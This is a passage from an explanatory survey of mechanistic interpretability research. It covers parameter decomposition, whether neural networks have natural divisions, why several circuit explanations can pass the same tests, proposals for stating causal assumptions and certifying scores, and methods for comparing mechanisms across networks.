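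Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use. On average, 205 of these, or about 2%, mattered for any one token. This suggests that the model is modular, though the method was designed to find a division with few active pieces.

They also tested for feature splitting by varying the number of pieces available from about 19,000 to 156,000. The number active at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all of their latents, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. This is the best evidence so far that a method can find how finely a network is itself divided, instead of dividing it as finely as the researcher chose, but it comes from one method and small models.

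The division is still only approximate. If the model keeps just the pieces with some importance on the current input, its loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training computation. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces also matter a great deal. Removing such pieces at random did moderate damage, but a longer adversarial search could always find more damaging removals. The difference between the altered and original predictions, measured on a standard scale, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320.

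### Larger models

When the work came out in May 2026, its developers called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in a post narrated by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). Cao and colleagues published a less encouraging comparison in September. They applied the same method to single tables of weights in Gemma-2-2B, with about two billion parameters, and Qwen-3-8B, with about eight billion. They then gave a language model five texts, four of which activate the same piece, and asked it to pick out the fifth. It was right about as often as if it had guessed.

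Cao and colleagues argue that a table of weights can be divided in many ways, and that the weights alone do not show which division the model uses. They therefore learn the pieces jointly with a sparse autoencoder, and each piece is on exactly when the matching latent is active. Training also compares the table's own output with the original, instead of relying on effects at the end of the network. They divided all 72 main tables of GPT-2 small this way, as well as one table in each of the two larger models. These were the largest networks to which parameter decomposition had been applied by late 2026, though it covered only a tiny part of the two largest.

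Their judge found these pieces fairly easy to interpret, but the results with random transformers make that weak evidence. In a more relevant test, Cao and colleagues picked latents from an autoencoder they had trained separately, removed the pieces with the largest estimated effect on each latent, and measured how far the change was confined to that latent. The table gives the result relative to removing the same number of random pieces, so a value of 1 means no better than random.

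| Pieces from | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' method | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| a transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 method | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

These figures favour the first two methods, but the test is biased towards them. It judges every division by its effects on an autoencoder's latents, and the first two methods obtain their parts in a similar way to that autoencoder. Cao and colleagues also left out the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or harmful effects in their experiments. That requirement should prevent feature splitting. Their method scales better, but without this safeguard its pieces may depend on the researcher's settings as much as an autoencoder's latents do.

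The comparison also makes the distinction between dividing activations and dividing weights less clear. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition, since each latent reads along one direction and writes along another. Bushnaq and colleagues still consider the difference important, because a transcoder replaces a layer with a much wider one, which might perform computations that the original layer could not. Any combination of the pieces in their own decomposition is a possible setting of the original network's weights.

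### One division or many

Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a neural network "at its joints". The phrase goes back to Plato, who compared good classification to skilled butchery. The phrase suggests that a network has natural boundaries and that a method fails if it misses them. On this view, feature splitting and disagreements between methods are signs that researchers haven't yet found the right tool.

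Williams and colleagues argue that a network need not have one true division. They point to the life sciences, where researchers study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules. One explanation can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity, while another explains it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more real or more mechanistic. In their view, we should judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and the best one for detecting deception may not be the best one for controlling a model's outputs.

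The biological examples support only part of this conclusion. Organs consist of cells, and an organ's boundary does not cut through its cells. Someone who believes in joints can accept any number of levels that nest in this way. They only have to deny that two divisions can be equally good if their boundaries cross, as the boundaries of the two groupings in the spam filter do.

A single division would be more plausible if methods with different training objectives, such as transcoders and parameter decomposition, found the same parts in the same large model, apart from differences in how finely they divided them. The methods would also have to keep agreeing when the training text and the number of parts allowed were changed. Even then, their agreement would not be conclusive, because they might share a bias, just as autoencoders find tidy latents in random networks. The same parts would also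 have to work best for different purposes, such as predicting errors, repairing them and monitoring the model.

Williams and colleagues' view would gain support if a network could be divided in two ways whose boundaries cross, where both divisions are faithful to the weights and about equally short to describe, and each works better than the other for some purpose. The instability of sparse autoencoders is not enough to support the view, because a poor method would also give unstable results on a network with clear natural divisions.

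The evidence so far is mixed on whether networks have natural divisions. Two results are what we would expect if they do. The number of pieces in Bushnaq and colleagues' small model stayed steady, and dividing a modular addition network by frequency helped researchers rebuild its function, improve it slightly and follow its progress during training. But nobody has yet shown that different methods find the same parts in a large language model, and the benchmark results suggest that the most popular method doesn't find parts that work better than neurons.

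Bushnaq and colleagues do not defend the strongest version of the metaphor. In a footnote they remark that one would first have to accept that real networks contain "ground truth" mechanisms. They also think complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because an adversarial search can exploit faint noise in otherwise idle circuits. They suggest deciding how much robustness is enough by considering which ablations people will want to perform, and on which inputs. A researcher's purpose would then help determine how closely the parts must fit the network. It may also determine how many parts an explanation mentions, since Bushnaq and colleagues would like future versions of their method to rank the parts by importance. A short account could then use only the top of the list, though every account would draw on the same list.

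## How far the evidence can single out one explanation

Even when researchers agree on how to divide a network, several explanations of it may pass every test they have run. Two small networks from the discussion of ablation show how this happens:

- Backup: *p* = *x*, *q* = ReLU(*x* − *p*), *y* = *p* + *q*
- Redundancy: *p* = *x*, *q* = *x*, *y* = the larger of *p* and *q*

Suppose a researcher knows that a network works in one of these two ways. They can change *p* and *q*, but they compare only outputs, as when measuring interchange-intervention accuracy. The table gives the output for *x* = 1.

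| Intervention | Backup | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| *p* set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *q* set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *q* set to 1 | 2 | 1 |

No ablation distinguishes the two networks. Setting *p* to some other value doesn't help either, because *y* is then the larger of *p* and *x* in both. The difference appears only when the researcher sets *q* to 1.

Hypotheses form an equivalence class if the available evidence cannot distinguish them. The answer to a question is identifiable if every hypothesis in the class implies the same answer. After the ablations, the effect of removing *p* alone is identifiable because it is zero in both networks. But we cannot identify whether *q* normally carries a copy of *x*, because it does so only in the network with redundancy.

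Which explanations the evidence can't tell apart depends on what the researcher can do. Reading the activation of *q* would settle the matter. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

### Counting the explanations that fit

Nobody can list every possible explanation of a language model, but researchers can come close for a tiny network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and three co-authors trained networks with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or". They then searched for every arrangement of logic gates that might explain the result. They kept the behaviour to be explained and the form of the explanation the same, so differences in either could not be the reason that two explanations both passed.

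They used three criteria:

- Circuit error is the share of inputs on which a circuit, run alone with the rest of the network removed, gives a different answer from the whole network. It had to be zero.
- Consistency concerns the gates. A threshold turns each neuron's activation into 0 or 1, so that we can read the neuron as a logic gate. The gate must give the right value whenever we apply it to the values of the neurons that feed into it.
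- Interchange-intervention accuracy had to be 1 for every variable of a proposed algorithm.

In one network, 85 circuits had zero error, and each had 536 consistent interpretations on average. The researchers also worked in the reverse order, starting with two algorithms for "exclusive or" and searching the network for places that matched them. Both algorithms mapped onto the network with perfect accuracy, in a total of 159 different ways.

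For another network trained on the same task, the researchers listed all 56 formulas of limited depth that compute "exclusive or", and the interchange test excluded all but four. The test therefore does not justify calling any one of those four "the" algorithm the network uses.

A single neuron from that network shows why there are so many interpretations. Its activation is above 0.321 only when both inputs are 0, and below −0.003 only when both are 1. The neuron computes "neither" if the threshold is set at 0.321, and "not both" if it is set at −0.003. Both descriptions are true, because the neuron has at least three activation levels. They conflict only if someone also claims that the network uses one gate and not the other. Similarly, adding an idle neuron to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit, so many of the 85 probably overlap. The totals therefore make the explanations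 seem to disagree more than they do.

Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either. The researchers also doubt that we should dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it involves one more neuron.

The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, presumably because it left less of the network unused.

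These are toy networks with only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so there are few inputs on which rival explanations could differ. The researchers reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The circuit interpretations required only thresholds on single neurons, whereas the theorem concerns unrestricted alignment maps.

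### Saying what a causal claim leaves open

Pearl's ladder sorts claims by the kind of evidence they need, but evidence of the right kind may still fit several answers. Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers who make a causal claim to state the exact quantity they claim to know, the class of interventions that defines it, and the alternatives their evidence leaves open.

Someone who had run only ablations on the network with a backup might write that *p* is idle. Under this proposal, they would instead write that setting *p* to 0 does not change the output, that they tried only ablations, and that another neuron may have taken over its role.

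Activation patching often leads to a similar overstatement. Suppose a researcher restores the right answer by copying the activations of a few attention heads from one run into another, and calls these heads "the mechanism". The experiment shows that changing these heads is enough to change the answer, on average, over the prompts tested. It does not show that the heads are necessary, or that no other set would work as well. Joshi and colleagues recommend also corrupting the same heads in a normal run to see whether the answer gets worse. This narrows the alternatives but does not eliminate them, because later layers may compensate for the corrupted heads.

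Sparse autoencoders have a more basic version of the problem. If we rotate all the latents and let the decoder undo the rotation, the reconstruction is just as good, but each latent now mixes several of the old ones. We therefore cannot identify the right latents from reconstruction error alone. The penalty on active latents excludes many such mixtures, but Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse solutions can score about equally well.

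The right kind of variation in the data would single out one solution. In an earlier project, Joshi and others trained autoencoders on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. They proved that this recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, the method cannot separate them.

How precisely we need to identify the latent variables depends on the purpose. According to Joshi and colleagues, classifying texts requires knowing them only up to a linear change of coordinates. Steering may require identifying the subspace that belongs to a concept, and editing one piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual latent variables.

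The proposal is limited because researchers can list only the alternatives they have thought of. For several years, nobody who patched activations would have listed a dormant pathway. Naming the class of interventions is easier and probably more useful, because readers can then look for interventions outside it.

### An audit of published papers

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (May 2026) turn a similar idea into a reporting rule. They argue that researchers often report a good score as if it established a causal claim, without stating what else would have to be true. The table adapts their examples.

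| Method | What researchers report | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| activation patching | how much the output changes | whether the effect went through a dormant or parallel pathway |
| sparse autoencoders | how steering a latent changes behaviour | whether a different set of latents would do as well |
| causal abstraction | interchange-intervention accuracy | whether the search found a spurious match, such as a parasite feature |
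| probing with ablation | the effect of the ablation | whether the same information is also stored elsewhere |

Lin and Liu first examined ten well-known papers. None had a section devoted to such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five used a score as causal support without separating the two questions, and three others did so with caveats. The remaining two separated the questions, and both were critiques of existing methods.

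They then had two people independently code 30 papers. The coders found no dedicated section in any of them either, and between 19 and 26 of the papers treated a score as causal support, depending on how disagreements were resolved.

The larger audit is weak evidence. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and similar information, so they could hardly have found a section on assumptions in the main text. They also agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions only 57% of the time, and their agreement after correcting for chance was 0.26, where 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu attribute the disagreement to papers stating their assumptions unclearly, but unclear coding rules could equally explain it. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the exact counts depend on those rules and that they chose the ten papers deliberately, so neither sample shows how common the practice is.

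Their proposal doesn't depend on the counts. A paper that makes a causal claim would have to:

1. state in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about association;
2. name the strategy that is supposed to establish it;
3. list its assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each;
4. for each main assumption, test it, show what happens if it is violated, or say what finding would count against it;
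5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Explanations of neural networks could follow the example of econometrics, where researchers are expected to state the conditions under which their data reveal a causal effect. For the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small, those conditions would include that the circuit contains every relevant pathway and that patching does not activate other pathways.

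Lin and Liu concede that such sections could become boilerplate, which seems likely if reviewers check only that the sections exist. But other researchers can test a specific assumption, even one stated reluctantly.

### Certifying a score

A score may also be unreliable because it comes from too few tests, or because a researcher stopped testing when the result looked good. Asiaee (2026) offers a statistical remedy in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. The researcher first declares which inputs and interventions the claim covers and how often each should occur. Each test then gives a score between 0 and 1, and the claim is about the average score over all the tests the researcher could have drawn.

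If the number of tests *n* is fixed in advance, a standard result guarantees that the measured average lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

of the true average, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a margin of 0.05 and a probability of 95%, this takes 738 tests. The guarantee no longer holds if the researcher keeps looking at the results and stops at a convenient moment. Asiaee therefore uses wider margins, chosen so that with 95% probability the true average stays inside them at every step. A refined version, which takes account of how much the scores vary, needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the experiments.

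The certificate covers only the declared interventions. Asiaee removed half of the 512 neurons in one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, then tested whether the smaller network responded to interchange interventions as the original did. When each remaining neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. With a 50% chance, they agreed 69% of the time. A claim that the smaller network is "99% faithful" is therefore incomplete without the swapping rule.

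A certificate also does not single out an explanation. Asiaee tested five circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with between 3 and 13 attention heads. Restoring any of them in a corrupted run recovered 96% to 97% of the model's normal preference for the right name. All five passed the 90% mark within 118 prompts. Asiaee says that the method addresses estimation, not identification. It can establish that each circuit scores well, but not which one, if any, the model relies on.

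### Testing the tests

Testing whether a measure can detect a wrong explanation requires systems whose right explanation is already known. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten such systems in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They include a gas of simulated particles with the gas laws as its explanation, populations of predators and prey, a transformer compiled from a known program, and the MOS 6502 microprocessor. For each system, the researchers also made explanations that were wrong in a known way, then tried more than thirty measures on the right and wrong explanations.

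Measures based on prediction, information content or similarity did not reliably separate right explanations from wrong ones. Causal measures did better, but one of them, interchange-intervention accuracy, detected the error in only two of six experiments with subtle planted errors. One reason is that it compares only outputs, so it can miss a mistake about an intermediate variable.

Méloux and colleagues' own measure, causal abstraction error, detected all six errors. It intervenes on several variables at once and also disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. If the explanation is right to leave them out, disturbing them should change nothing. Without this check, the measure missed two of the six.

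The check is strict, as we can see from the earlier network with a dormant neuron:

*h*₁ = *x*,  *h*₂ = 0,  *h*₃ = *x*,  *y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

An explanation on which *h*₃ alone carries *x* to the output is correct for every input. But it leaves out *h*₂, and setting *h*₂ to 2 raises the output by 4, so the check would count against it. This is fair if the explanation is meant to show that nothing else could affect the output, but it seems too harsh if the aim was to explain what the network does without intervention.

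Rare errors take many tests to find. In the compiled transformers, which rank the items in a list, a wrong explanation failed only when the first item was the smallest, so the number of tests needed to detect it grew in proportion to the length of the list. If an explanation fails on a share *s* of random tests, we need about 3/*s* tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A failure that occurs once in a thousand tests therefore requires about 3,000 tests.

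Méloux and colleagues designed the measure that these results favour, and they chose the systems it was tested on. They acknowledge that a gerrymandered map can still pass if it is complicated enough. The benchmark also allows a system to have more than one right explanation. For the microprocessor, it accepts one in terms of logic gates and another in terms of the instructions that programmers use.

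### When several explanations survive

Whether non-uniqueness matters depends partly on its source. The network with a backup and the one with redundancy really are different, and the researcher failed to tell them apart only because they hadn't run the experiment that would distinguish them. In an artificial network, they can usually run it. But we already know everything about the activations of the neuron that computes both "neither" and "not both", and no further experiment would show that one of the two descriptions is false.

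In either case, we cannot call an explanation "the" mechanism if we know that a different one passes the same tests. A developer who believes they have found the only circuit behind a harmful behaviour may disable it and consider the problem solved, even though another circuit can still produce the behaviour. People also tend to feel they understand something only when they have a single coherent story, not several incompatible ones.

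Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Interventionists have a particular reason to accept several explanations of a neural network in the same way. If an explanation is good because it answers what-if questions, and all the explanations that fit the evidence give the same answers to the questions we care about, it is hard to say what we lose by not choosing between them.

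Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turned this thought into a procedure. They start with a set of candidate explanations that fit the observed data, and a limit on how large an intervention may be. They then:

1. look for a permitted intervention on which two of the remaining candidates disagree;
2. carry it out on the real system;
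3. discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result;
4. repeat until no permitted intervention divides the candidates that are left.

If the true explanation was in the original set, the procedure never discards it. The explanations left at the end then include the true one, and all of them make the same predictions about every permitted intervention, so those predictions must be correct even for interventions that nobody carried out. In the opening example, if only ablations are permitted, the procedure stops immediately and keeps both candidates. If setting *q* to 1 is permitted, the procedure carries out that intervention and discards one candidate.

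Khanzadeh and colleagues studied networks that judge whether a selected handwritten digit is large or small. In the training images, large digits were reddish and small ones greenish. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from the labels based on shape 26% of the time. This happened because the networks had learned to use colour, which more images of the same kind could not have revealed.

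The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish, within a small tolerance, what a network would do under all the permitted edits. The result was correct in all 1,728 runs where the true explanation was among the candidates.

The procedure could fail without warning when the true explanation was not among the candidates. In some networks, the researchers had added a route that bypassed an internal unit on which every candidate relied. The candidates all wrongly predicted that setting this unit would affect the answer, and because they agreed, the procedure never tested the prediction. With a high limit on interventions, 97% of the runs on these networks ended with a worthless guarantee. Twenty more random interventions exposed 69% of these guarantees.

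When several explanations fit the evidence and agree about the interventions of interest, the lack of a unique explanation is harmless only if one of them is right about those interventions. For a language model, nobody can be confident of having listed enough candidates to include one that is right.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

For some purposes, we may not need to choose an explanation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks work the same way, without first determining how they work. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

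Nobody can check every such network, so researchers approximate by making variants of each network, changing components that don't matter for the task. They then test whether the hidden states of one variant of network A are closer to those of another variant of A or to those of network B. If A and B work in the same way, each result should occur about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the variants of A always resemble each other more, and the same is true of B, the score is 0.

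Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose programs they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting. For each program they produced 100 transformers with different designs and weights. Pairs of networks that followed the same program had high scores. Pairs that followed different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. Whether two sorting programs count as the same explanation again depends on the grain, and a graded score suits that question better than a yes or no.

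They then compared language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on indirect object identification. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies of circuits had found the same division. If such results hold up, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion.

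The method does not fully avoid the problem of identifiability. To make variants of a language model, Sun and Toneva had to know which components matter. They relied on published circuits, but other circuits may also fit. Models in one family also share their training data and general design, so their hidden states might be similar for reasons unrelated to how they solve this task. The sorting and counting test avoids this difficulty because its networks varied in design, but it used human-written programs rather than algorithms that networks had learned.
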